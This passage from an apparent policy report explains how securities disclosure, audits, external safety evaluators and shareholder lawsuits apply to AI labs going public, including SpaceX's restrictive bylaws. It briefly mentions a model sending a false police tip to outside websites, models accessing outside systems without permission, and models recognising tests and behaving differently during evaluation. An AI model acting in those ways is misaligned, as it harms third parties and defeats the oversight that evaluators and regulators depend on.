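The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the flaw that October, and investors led by Rhode Island's public pension fund sued. A district judge dismissed the case, *In re Alphabet*, but a federal appeals court revived most of it in 2021. The court held that a warning that something might happen can mislead a reasonable investor if it has already happened. Alphabet pointed out that it had fixed the flaw before it filed, but the court said the fix did not remove the consequences for a company that relies on its users' trust.

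Alphabet settled in 2024 for $350 million without admitting wrongdoing, so no jury decided whether it had misled anyone. The payment was 0.1% of its revenue that year.

Under the ruling, the date Anthropic discovered the police tip would have mattered if the company had been listed. In an August 10-Q, it could have warned that its models "could" send false information to outside websites, because it did not yet know that one had. Using the same wording in November would have been risky if the incidents were material. A careful lawyer would change "could" to "have, and could again". That is more honest, but readers still wouldn't learn what the model did, where or how often.

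### Labs inside Alphabet and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab have been part of listed companies for years, yet their parents' annual reports contain remarkably little about them.

Under American accounting rules, a company must publish separate results for its main operating segments. An operating segment is a part of the business that can earn revenue, has its own financial figures, and has results that the chief executive (or whoever allocates resources) regularly reviews. The company must normally report a segment separately if it accounts for at least 10% of revenue, profit or loss, or assets. If a research lab builds models for other divisions and earns no revenue of its own, it need not be a segment, however much it spends.

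Meta reports two segments in its 10-K for 2025. Family of Apps, which includes Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, made an operating profit of $102.5 billion. Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses, lost $19.2 billion. Investors have argued about the Reality Labs figure every quarter since Meta began publishing it. They can't do the same for Meta's AI lab, because Meta includes the lab's costs in these two segments, mostly in Family of Apps.

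Alphabet divides its business into Google Services, Google Cloud and Other Bets, which includes the driverless-car company Waymo. It reports the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", together with items such as philanthropy and some legal settlements, so readers can't tell what Google DeepMind spends or how much of that goes to safety. A little more is public in Britain, where private companies must also publish accounts. DeepMind's British subsidiary files them each year, though its income comes mostly from other Alphabet companies.

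The parent's size matters for individual events too. An AI failure that cost $1 billion would equal about 0.25% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, but 25% of the revenue of a stand-alone lab that took in $4 billion.

In *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist*, the AI Disclosures Project suggests extending the reasoning behind segment reporting. It argues that a company should publish any figure its managers use to run a business line, such as time spent on a platform or the number of safety incidents. This would take little extra work because the company already has the figures. The danger is that managers would stop measuring anything that might embarrass the company.

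### Proposals for AI-incident reports

The same group wants the SEC to issue guidance on which AI activities and risks are material and where to disclose them in the 10-K and 8-K. It also proposes a dedicated report for AI incidents, modelled on the 2023 cyber rule, which it calls "successful".

That rule's success is disputed. Many companies filed early reports under Item 1.05 about attacks they had not found to be material, and in May 2024 SEC staff asked them to use the optional item instead. A year later, banking and securities trade groups petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05, arguing that a public report during an attack helps the attackers. In November 2023, shortly before the rule took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims had failed to report the gang's attack.

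A close copy of the rule would also miss incidents like the police tip, because companies would report only what they judged material to investors. A definition covering only the companies' own systems would also exclude harm to other systems.

Mining offers a better model. In 2010, after an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia, Congress required listed mine operators to file an 8-K within four business days when federal inspectors find an imminent danger at a mine, whether or not the danger matters to the operator's share price. An equivalent rule for AI would need to list the events that trigger a filing, such as a model gaining access to an outside system without permission. It would also need someone other than the lab to confirm those events, and AI has no counterpart to the federal mine inspectors. The rule would not cover private labs, which is a good reason to put it in an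 AI law instead.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the agency on investors' behalf, made a more modest recommendation in December 2025. It wanted companies to define "artificial intelligence", describe how their boards oversee it, and report separately on its material effects on their operations and their customers. Most of this is aimed at ordinary companies that use AI, and none of it would require companies to report particular incidents.

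Atkins was unenthusiastic even about that. He argued that existing rules already cover any material effect of AI and that the SEC should resist writing a new requirement for every new development. He has a point about definitions, which go out of date quickly. But the existing rules let companies judge what is material, and the AI Disclosures Project complains that companies read those rules narrowly.

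### Reporting twice a year

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three 10-Qs with a single half-year report, Form 10-S. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S* explains that a company would choose this by ticking a box on its 10-K and cover the second half of the year in its next 10-K. An auditor would review the half-year accounts but not have to audit them, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026).

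The SEC wants to cut costs and give companies more flexibility. Companies could still voluntarily announce results for the other quarters, according to Fenwick's *SEC Proposal Would Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S* (2026). Supporters also say quarterly reports push managers to think in three-month periods, and there is some evidence for this. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam studied American companies as they moved to more frequent reporting between 1950 and 1970, and found that the companies then invested less.

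*SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute, which represent or certify financial professionals, warned that half-yearly reporting would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients. The SEC required only half-yearly reports from 1955 to 1970. *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back* (Persson, 2026) argues that letting companies choose between quarterly and half-yearly reports could make reporting less standardised.

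Britain's experience suggests that ending mandatory quarterly reports might have only a small effect. Britain dropped the requirement in 2014, and by the end of 2015 fewer than a tenth of listed companies had stopped issuing them. Companies that want investors' money have good reasons to keep them informed. The companies that stop may be those with the most to hide, though some will stop just because they are small.

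The difference between quarterly and half-yearly reporting could matter more for AI labs because they change so fast. Half-yearly accounts would have combined Anthropic's first-quarter operating loss with its second-quarter profit and shown only a loss of $0.70 billion. Under the present rules, an established company with Anthropic's third-quarter loss would have to report it by about 9 November. Under the proposal, it could wait until the 10-K, due around 1 March, and report the loss there only as part of the full-year total.

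Safety information would also come later. Each 10-Q must update the risk factors and legal proceedings, so a serious problem that a lab found in September should appear in its November report. The SEC says companies would still have to file 8-Ks after major events and fraud would still be banned. That answer is reasonable for a merger or a change of auditor but poor for AI incidents, because most of them fit no compulsory 8-K item. The fraud ban would also help less, because a company that files fewer reports makes fewer statements that an omission could make misleading.

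More than 200,000 people commented on the proposal and 99% of them opposed it, according to Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), which cites a tracker at Ohio State University. Keep It Quarterly is a campaign that lets supporters comment in two minutes, so the figures reflect how well opponents organised more than what investors think. The campaign says that SEC Chairman Atkins attributed the response to "a misunderstanding" and that the SEC intends to go ahead.

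The plan was still a proposal in autumn 2026. A separate rule change now lets a single commissioner act for the whole SEC, which Behar (2026) complains about in *A one-person quorum*, and this may make the plan easier to adopt. Even after adoption, companies on Nasdaq could not switch at once. The National Law Review points out that Nasdaq has its own rule requiring quarterly figures, but expects the exchanges to consider changing such rules to match.

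## What auditors check, and what they do not

Of a listed company's regular reports, only the 10-K contains audited accounts. The company's managers write the accounts, and an outside auditor tests a sample of the transactions, balances and estimates behind them, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts as a whole are free of material error. The opinion provides what auditors call "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee. A 10-Q gets only a review, in which the auditor mostly questions managers and looks for figures that don't fit.

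### How a private audit differs from a listed one

Federal law does not generally require a private company to have an audit, but investors and lenders often require one by contract. Normally only they and the company see the results, so the public saw OpenAI's audited figures for 2025 only through a leak. The auditor follows the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's own association, and another accounting firm reviews the auditor's work every three years.

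Auditors of listed companies followed their profession's own standards until Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Enron, an energy company, had collapsed the year before after hiding its debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for these auditors, inspects them, and can fine or ban them. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its rules.

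The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other audit firms at least every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and check whether the firm gathered enough evidence for its opinions. In their 2024 inspections, they found that the firm had gathered too little evidence in 39% of the audits they examined, and in 20% at the four largest firms. They pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. A poor audit also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The published reports leave out the clients' names, so if inspectors criticised Anthropic's audit, its shareholders would not learn of it there.

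Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the PCAOB has proposed rescinding some standards it adopted in 2024, including one that requires the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control.

A listed company's auditor must also be more independent than a private company's. The audit firm can't keep the client's books, design its financial systems or run its internal audits, and the partner in charge must hand over to a colleague after five years. Auditors of private companies may do some of this work, with safeguards. At a listed company, an audit committee of independent directors hires, pays and supervises the auditor, so executives can't easily dismiss an auditor who challenges them. A newly listed company has a year to make the whole committee independent, which gives Anthropic until November 2027.

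The chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify each 10-K and 10-Q. Under Section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley, they state that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also state that they have told the auditor about any fraud by managers. Section 906 requires a second certificate and sets criminal penalties of up to $5 million and 20 years in prison for an executive who willfully signs a false one. Proving what an executive knew is hard. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under Section 906, denied knowing about a huge accounting fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005 even though five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

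The Section 302 certification covers the whole 10-K, so the chief executive of a listed lab vouches for what it says about dangerous models, even though the auditor doesn't check those statements.

### Controls and material weaknesses

A control over financial reporting is a routine that prevents accounting errors or catches them in time. Suppose a lab sells its models through a cloud provider, which sends a monthly statement of what customers used. One employee compares the statement with the lab's own usage logs, and a second investigates any large difference and approves the figure before it goes into the accounts.

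If nobody made that comparison, the lab could have a material weakness, a flaw in its controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error getting through. If half of Anthropic's $17.0 billion of third-quarter revenue came through cloud partners, as it did in 2025, a 5% error in those sales would be $425 million, or three-quarters of its operating loss for the quarter.

A company can have a material weakness in its internal controls even when its accounts are correct, because the test is whether the controls could let a material error through. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess the controls every year and report any material weakness. Section 404(b) requires the auditor to test the controls too and publish its own opinion, called the internal control attestation.

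Without an attestation, an auditor still studies the controls to plan its audit. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) points out that the auditor must tell managers and the audit committee in writing about any material weakness it finds. But the auditor tests the controls less thoroughly and gives the public no opinion on them.

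### When Anthropic's controls get an outside check

Anthropic's first 10-K, for 2026, will contain audited accounts and the executives' certifications but does not have to include a report on internal controls. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes to Overhaul the Public-Company Reporting Framework* (2026) notes that management first has to assess those controls in the second annual report after an IPO.

The attestation requirement depends on a company's size and how long it has been reporting. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026) sets out the tests for the strictest tier, which the SEC calls large accelerated filers. A company must have a public float (the market value of the shares that insiders don't hold) of at least $700 million at mid-year, have been reporting for 12 months, and have filed one annual report. Large companies that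 list must wait to enter this tier because of the 12-month test, although Cleary Gottlieb's *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026) describes them as entering it "immediately".

Anthropic should pass all the tests by 31 December 2027, so its second 10-K must include both management's assessment and the auditor's attestation. That will be about 15 months after the IPO. SpaceX has the same timetable despite listing five months earlier, because it too will have been reporting for less than a year at the end of 2026. Companies with annual revenue below $1.235 billion can qualify for an exemption from the attestation for up to five years, but both labs' parent companies are far too big.

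On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed extending a similar break to every newly listed company, whatever its size. Under the proposal, a company would enter the strictest tier only after 60 months of reporting and two consecutive years with a public float of at least $2 billion. Anthropic would reach 60 months in November 2031.

| Anthropic's annual report | Present rules | Under the SEC's proposal |
|---|---|---|
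| For 2026 | Due 31 March 2027: audited accounts, no report on controls | The same, with risk factors optional if the rule took effect in time |
| For 2027 | Due 29 February 2028: management's assessment and auditor's attestation | Due 30 March 2028: management's assessment only |
| For 2028, 2029 and 2030 | Both each year | Management's assessment only |
| For 2031 | Both | Both, due 1 March 2032, if its float was at least $2 billion in mid-2030 and mid-2031 |

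The proposal would therefore delay the first mandatory attestation by four years. *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs* (Ho, 2026) quotes an accountant who said SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit.

### Lighter terms for four companies in five

The SEC estimates that the lighter terms would apply to 4,825 companies, or 80.7% of those it regulates this way. About 1,600 of them must have an attestation now and would no longer need one. Companies on the lighter terms could also publish two years of audited accounts instead of three and disclose less about executive pay.

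They could leave the risk factors out of their 10-Ks and 10-Qs as well. For a lab whose prospectus had 93 pages of them, that would remove one of the few places where the rules call for regular updates on its models' dangers. Labs might include them anyway. Cleary Gottlieb notes that most small companies already exempt do so, and Gibson Dunn explains that the warnings may help companies in court. But a company that warns voluntarily has more say over what to cover and how often to update it.

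The SEC wants to make listing cheaper so that more companies do it. CFO Dive reports Atkins's argument that more listings would "protect and benefit investors" because even a lightly regulated public company discloses more than a private one. The SEC also says it is returning the strictest tier to roughly its original coverage. When the SEC created that tier in 2005, the $700 million threshold covered about 18% of companies and 95% of the market's value. That threshold now covers 35% of companies, while a $2 billion threshold would cover about a fifth of companies and 93.5% of the market's value.

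Those figures come from 2024 filings, before SpaceX and Anthropic listed. The lighter group's 6.5% of the market was then worth roughly $3 trillion. Anthropic's IPO price valued it at $1.5 trillion, so it alone could increase the group's value by up to half, depending on the size of insiders' stake.

Georgiev (2026), the law professor who blames looser private-market rules for the decline in listings, supports simplifying the tiers but asked the SEC not to adopt this version. He argues that the SEC would turn the temporary relief Congress gave new companies into a permanent default for most companies. He also objects to measuring the strictest tier by its share of the market's value. Under current law, the test is what matters to each company's own shareholders, and they don't benefit from better disclosure at a larger company.

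His best examples are companies that already comply. GE Vernova, an energy business that General Electric spun off in 2024, has a public float of $144 billion and an auditor's opinion on its controls. Because it has reported separately for less than 60 months, it could move to the lighter terms as soon as the rule took effect. Reddit, with a float of $21 billion, could do the same. Neither company seems to need more time to prepare for an obligation it already meets.

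Georgiev also doubts that Congress gave the SEC enough power to do this. Sarbanes-Oxley exempts companies outside certain tiers from the attestation and lets the SEC define those tiers. The SEC would use that power to exempt about 60% of the companies that now need an attestation. Under the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to take a step of great economic or political significance, and Georgiev thinks this exemption might be such a step.

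The five-year exemption is the weakest part of the proposal for companies as large as the frontier labs. The SEC seems to have seen the problem, since it asked the public whether "the very largest new registrants" need five years and whether they should have an attestation sooner. Excluding the largest companies would do little harm to the proposal's main purpose, which is to help smaller ones.

Comments on the proposed rule closed on 20 July, and the SEC does not appear to have adopted it yet. On 18 November, Morrison Foerster noted in *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), which covers a separate plan, that many of the SEC's recent proposals were not final and that existing disclosure rules still applied. Companies have to plan their 2027 audits around the current calendar.

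The New York Stock Exchange has made a similar proposal about internal auditors, the employees or contractors who check a company's own processes. Cohn (2026) reports in *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* that newly listed companies would get up to five years to set up an internal audit function, and that the Institute of Internal Auditors opposes this. The proposal would not affect Anthropic or SpaceX, because Nasdaq doesn't require an internal audit function.

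### What attestation achieves and costs

According to the SEC's proposal, about 5% of companies in the strictest tier have reported a material weakness in recent years, compared with 16% in the middle tier, where companies generally need an attestation too, and 42% in the lowest tier, where they don't. About a quarter of companies in the lowest tier had reported one four years in a row. These gaps are weak evidence of attestation's effect, because small companies have fewer accountants and would have weaker controls anyway.

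Better evidence comes from what auditors find. A 2011 study by SEC staff concluded that auditors' testing had generally revealed weaknesses that managers had not disclosed. Other research links weak controls to later fraud and to more restatements, which are corrections to published accounts. Ge, Koester and McVay estimated in 2017 that exempting small companies had saved them $388 million in audit fees over eight years. They put the cost at $719 million in lost earnings at companies that did not fix weaknesses, plus $935 million because share prices were slow to reflect hidden weaknesses.

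By contrast, a more recent study, which the SEC also cites, looked at companies with revenue below $100 million that the SEC newly exempted in 2020. It found no significant decline in their controls or the quality of their accounts. Auditing standards had improved by then, so a separate opinion on controls may now add less than it used to. Companies might also maintain good controls for a few years after an exemption before letting them weaken, which a study so soon after the change could miss.

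Attestation adds noticeably to a small company's costs. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, studied 98 companies that lost their exemption and found that their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000 that year. Attestation also takes staff time. Fewer than 6% of exempt companies chose to have an attestation in 2024, so most evidently thought it wasn't worth the money. Their choice is some evidence against attestation, but managers don't bear all the losses from misleading accounts, and some would rather not know what an auditor might find.

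None of these studies covered companies like the frontier labs. The labs have the revenue of very large companies, so the cost is trivial. A hundred times the median fee increase would be less than three hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. But the labs share some features with the companies whose controls tend to fail, which are often young and unprofitable. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025, and its accounting systems had to keep up. The case for an early attestation is therefore much stronger for a lab than for a typical new company.

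Auditors still miss problems when they attest to a company's controls. In 2024 Macy's, a department-store chain, discovered that an employee had hidden about $151 million of delivery costs over nearly three years. The company's auditor had approved its controls during that time.

### Where the audit stops

An audit opinion covers the accounts and the notes to them, and an attestation covers the controls used to produce them. The auditor also reads the rest of the 10-K and must raise anything that contradicts the accounts, but gives no opinion on that material. If a lab writes in its 10-K that its new model refuses to help with biological weapons or beats a rival on a coding benchmark, the auditor does not test the model.

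The auditor checks the year's actual revenue, including whether the company counts partner sales gross or net. The audit does not cover annualized revenue, which accounting standards don't define.

The auditor's report on Anthropic's first 10-K must also describe any "critical audit matters", the parts of the accounts that required especially difficult judgment. At a lab these might include the value of its convertible notes or how it records sales through cloud providers. Readers will learn where the figures are least certain, but only for matters that are material to the accounts.

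Auditors consider safety mainly when safety problems cost the company money. A company has to record a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and it can estimate the amount, and the auditor checks whether the estimate is reasonable. An auditor might examine how SpaceX arrived at the $530 million it had set aside for litigation, but would not judge whether Grok's safety filters work. Harm that costs a company little can go unnoticed in an audit, as when Wells Fargo's auditor kept approving the bank's controls while bank employees opened fake accounts.

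### Evaluators inside the labs

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outsiders much deeper access to check their safety work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

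| | Financial auditor of a listed company | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The audit committee, from firms registered with the PCAOB | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | OpenAI, by agreement with each assessor |
| What they see | The evidence they need to judge the accounts and, for an attestation, the controls | Employee-like access for six people | What falls within an agreed scope |
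| What they may publish | An opinion in a largely standard form, once a year | Their own reports; Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions | Their own reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| What law stands behind them | Securities law, PCAOB discipline and liability to investors | No law requires the arrangement | No law requires the arrangement |

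The evaluators can publish far more than auditors can, which is one clear advantage. An auditor may spend months inside a company and then publish a few pages, mostly in standard wording. METR can explain what it tested, what worried it and where Anthropic disagreed. The public could learn more about a model from even a partly redacted report than from the company's 10-K.

An auditor has leverage because a listed company can't easily do without one. A company that refuses to show its auditor important evidence won't get a clean opinion, and it can't meet its filing duties without an acceptable audit. If it changes auditors, it must disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts in an 8-K. An auditor that finds a serious illegal act must tell the board, and if the company fails to deal with it, the matter can go to the SEC. No comparable law requires an AI lab to replace an evaluator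 who leaves, or requires the evaluator to report a dangerous model to the government.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the officials who work inside large banks. The access may be similar, but examiners work for the government, and a bank can't send them away. Examiners must also keep most of their findings confidential, so in that respect the comparison is unfair to METR.

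Evaluators also lack an agreed standard to judge against. Auditors can consult the same accounting rules on whether to count cloud sales gross or net, but evaluators looking at the same model may disagree about which dangers to test for, how hard to try to defeat its safeguards, and how much risk is acceptable. A law that only required labs to hire evaluators would leave those disagreements unsettled, and a lab could choose the evaluator with the easiest tests. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, as Anthropic warned in its prospectus.

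## Shareholders' votes and lawsuits, and how new listings limit them

Shareholders can try to vote out directors who ignored a problem and to win damages by suing. Auditors and evaluators can report the problem but can't do either. Public investors in SpaceX and Anthropic have almost no voting power, and SpaceX has also tried to rule out the kind of lawsuit that small investors depend on.

Shareholders bring two main kinds of lawsuit. In a securities class action, one case covers all the investors who say a false statement cost them money, and they share any payment. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its directors, and the company receives any payment.

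### Suing over a false statement

Most securities class actions rely on Rule 10b-5, the ban on fraud that the SEC adopted in 1942 under the 1934 act. The rule doesn't mention private lawsuits, but the courts have long allowed them.

Suppose a listed lab tells investors that its safeguards have blocked every attempt to get weapons advice from its model, while its own logs show dozens of successful attempts. Investors who sue must prove six things:

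| Element | In this example |
|---|---|
| A material false or misleading statement | The logs contradict the lab, and a reasonable investor would care |
| Intent or recklessness | An executive had seen the logs |
| A connection with buying or selling shares | The investor bought after the statement |
| Reliance | The investor bought because of the statement |
| A loss | The investor paid more than the shares were worth |
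| A loss that the falsehood caused | The shares fell because the truth came out, and not because the whole market fell |

Someone who already owned shares and kept them can't sue under this rule. If the share price doesn't move when the logs become public, nobody has a claim, however dangerous the model is. Under Section 11, which covers the prospectus, investors don't have to prove intent and usually don't have to prove reliance.

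Class actions would be almost impossible if thousands of investors each had to prove reliance by showing that they had read the statement. The Supreme Court removed that obstacle in *Basic v. Levinson*, the case about secret merger talks. It reasoned that the price of an actively traded share reflects what the company says in public, so anyone who buys at that price indirectly relies on a lie, even without hearing it. Courts therefore presume reliance. In *Halliburton v. Erica P. John Fund* (2014), the Court kept the presumption but let companies rebut it early in a case by showing that the statement did not affect the price.

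This presumption of reliance applies only where there is an active market for the shares. A private lab's investors can also sue for fraud, but each has to prove what they were told and that they relied on it. Listing therefore gives thousands of investors a practical way to sue together.

Congress made these suits harder to bring with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Companies had complained that lawyers sued whenever a share price fell and then pressed for a quick settlement. Under the act, investors must identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading, and state facts that support a "strong inference" of intent or recklessness. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that this inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation.

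The act also stops investors from demanding the company's internal documents until a judge has decided that their complaint is strong enough to proceed. They must therefore give strong reasons to think an executive knew the truth before they can read that executive's emails, and for evidence they have to rely on former employees, regulators and the press. The case against Alphabet over Google+ began with a newspaper story about an internal memo. The incident reports that labs send California would be little help, because the state keeps them confidential.

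Judges dismiss a little under half of these cases. Most of the rest settle, and fewer than 1% reach a verdict. Elon Musk was the defendant in two that did. A jury cleared him in 2023 over a tweet that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. He lost the other, over remarks that cast doubt on his $44 billion purchase of Twitter. Law360's *Musk Loses New Trial Bid In Twitter Investor Fraud Suit* reports that in July 2026 a judge refused him a new trial but trimmed the verdict.

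### Why investors sue together

Suppose the lab's shares fall from $100 to $97 when the truth about its logs comes out, and investors bought 200 million shares at the inflated price. Suppose also that suing would cost $5 million in fees for lawyers and expert witnesses, with a 40% chance of winning. Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins.

| Who sues | Loss at $3 a share | Average recovery at a 40% chance | Cost of suing |
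|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A saver with 1,000 shares | $3,000 | $1,200 | $5 million |
| A fund with 2 million shares | $6 million | $2.4 million | $5 million |
| All the buyers together | $600 million | $240 million | $5 million |

Neither the saver nor the fund would sue alone, but a law firm will take on the buyers' combined claim for a share of whatever it wins. Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* makes the same point about large investors, although Deminor has a commercial interest in such cases because it funds them.

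The buyers still wouldn't get much of their money back, because settlements typically recover less than a tenth of investors' estimated losses. If this case settled for 7%, or $42 million, and the lawyers took a quarter, the buyers would share $31.5 million. The saver would receive $157.50 for a $3,000 loss.

Critics, among them the law professor John Coffee, also object that shareholders mostly pay one another. If the lab pays the whole $42 million, a fund that owns 1% of the lab and made 1% of the affected purchases loses $420,000 in the value of its stake and gets $315,000 back. The other $105,000 goes to lawyers. In practice the lab's insurers would pay much of the settlement, but the lab pays the premiums. The people who made the false statement usually pay nothing. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner looked for cases from 1980 to 2005 in which outside directors had paid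 from their own pockets, and found 13.

Defenders reply that the suits are mainly meant to deter. Executives dislike answering questions under oath and seeing their emails in court, and they can lose their jobs over a bad case. Insurers can charge more to companies that look likely to mislead people. The D&O Diary, a blog about insurance for directors and officers, describes the suits as both a deterrent and a remedy, and says shareholders need to sue collectively to afford them.

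The objection seems largely right about compensation, at least for investors with broad portfolios. It is weaker on deterrence, because a suit can hurt executives even when they pay none of the settlement, though it would deter them more if they did pay. The Twitter case was unusual because Musk was the defendant.

### Suing the directors for not watching

In a derivative suit, a shareholder argues that the directors harmed the company by failing in their duties. The suit doesn't require a false statement or a fall in the share price. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, the shareholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that at least half the directors couldn't consider the request impartially.

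One of those duties is oversight. *In re Caremark* (1996) concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after the government accused it of paying doctors for referrals. The court said directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. Under later decisions, directors can be liable if they made no real attempt to set up such a system, or if they had one and deliberately ignored its warnings, but not for poor judgment alone. The judge in *Caremark* called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

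For two decades shareholders almost never won on this theory. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made such claims more credible. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. A shareholder, Jack Marchand, used his right under Delaware law to inspect company records and got the board's minutes, which showed no regular discussion of food safety even though inspectors had repeatedly found problems. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

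Blue Bell's shares weren't listed, so a shareholder in a private AI lab incorporated in Delaware already has the same right to sue its directors. Using that right can be harder at a private company. Someone who invested through a special purpose vehicle owns part of the vehicle and may not count as a shareholder of the lab. Many startups also make employees give up their right to inspect records in return for shares.

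The best-known settlement since *Marchand* involved Boeing's directors. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders, including New York State's pension fund, alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had treated the first crash mainly as a public-relations problem. A judge allowed the case to proceed in September 2021, and the directors settled two months later for $237.5 million.

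Insurers paid the money to Boeing because the suit was on the company's behalf. The victims' families got nothing from this case. The sum was about 1% of the roughly $20 billion that the crisis cost Boeing. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety and an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns. Those changes were probably worth more than the money, but they didn't solve Boeing's problems, and in January 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight.

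Model safety is arguably as central to an AI lab as food safety was to Blue Bell. But Blue Bell and Boeing were subject to detailed safety regulations, and AI labs have far fewer. Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to monitor a business risk when the company broke no law. In 2022 a judge dismissed such a claim, partly for that reason, against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to break into government agencies. California's SB 53 therefore affects shareholders' rights indirectly, because it requires labs to follow their published safety frameworks and so gives directors legal obligations to oversee. A board with a safety committee that meets regularly would still face little risk of liability, even if the committee made bad decisions.

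### The SEC's change of policy on arbitration

A company can limit lawsuits by writing rules about them into its charter or bylaws, which bind everyone who buys its shares. It can, for example, require arbitration, in which a private tribunal decides the dispute instead of a court. For decades, when a company went public, SEC staff wouldn't let its registration take effect until it removed any such clause. A lawyer writing in Consumer Finance Monitor recalls the staff making a savings institution remove one about thirty years ago.

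On 17 September 2025, the SEC issued a policy statement saying that an arbitration clause would no longer delay a listing. The SEC argued that the Federal Arbitration Act, as the Supreme Court reads it, generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements unless Congress has clearly said otherwise. It would check only that the company had disclosed the clause. It took no position on whether any particular clause was enforceable and left that to the courts.

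### What SpaceX wrote into its bylaws

SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas and used the new policy nine months after the SEC announced it. The law professor Mohsen Manesh explains the terms in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026). The bylaws require shareholders to bring every dispute to the Texas Business Court, a state court that began hearing cases in 2024, and to arbitrate only if that court can't hear it. Only federal courts may hear claims under the 1934 act, so every Rule 10b-5 claim goes to arbitration.

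| Claim by a SpaceX shareholder | Where it goes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| False statement in the IPO prospectus (1933 act) | Texas Business Court | No class action |
| Fraud under Rule 10b-5 (1934 act) | Arbitration, once a court has ruled that the Business Court can't hear it | No class action |
| Derivative suit against directors | Texas Business Court | Shareholder must own at least 3% of the company |

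Some accounts describe the terms more simply. Chatman (2026), for example, says in *The SpaceX IPO and the New Frontier of Corporate Governance* that all claims under federal securities law must go to arbitration. Manesh reads the terms as letting claims about the IPO prospectus stay in the Texas court, and Consumer Finance Monitor broadly agrees.

The ban on class actions applies in court as well as in arbitration, and it protects the underwriters as well as SpaceX. Shareholders also give up the right to a jury. According to Deminor, only SpaceX may ask to combine separate claims.

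Arbitration is usually informal and leaves little room for appeal, but SpaceX designed a version that closely resembles a federal court case. The tribunal must follow rules of evidence and give written reasons, and a court can overturn its decisions for legal errors. Manesh concludes that only the class action is missing. The saver with a $3,000 loss could still bring a claim with most of the procedural protections of a federal court, but would have to pay $5 million to pursue it.

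The 3% rule limits derivative suits even more severely. SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion at its IPO price, so 3% was about $53 billion. Manesh's figure is $37 billion because he used an earlier valuation of $1.25 trillion. Apart from Musk, only a handful of the world's largest investors could hold that much, and smaller investors would struggle to reach it together.

Companies have a reasonable case for requiring shareholders to own a minimum amount of stock before suing, because otherwise someone with very little at stake can start a very large case. Richard Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he sued over Musk's pay package, then valued at up to $56 billion. A Delaware judge canceled the package in 2024, although the state's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025. A minimum of $1 million would address the concern about small shareholders, but SpaceX's minimum is more than 50,000 times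 higher.

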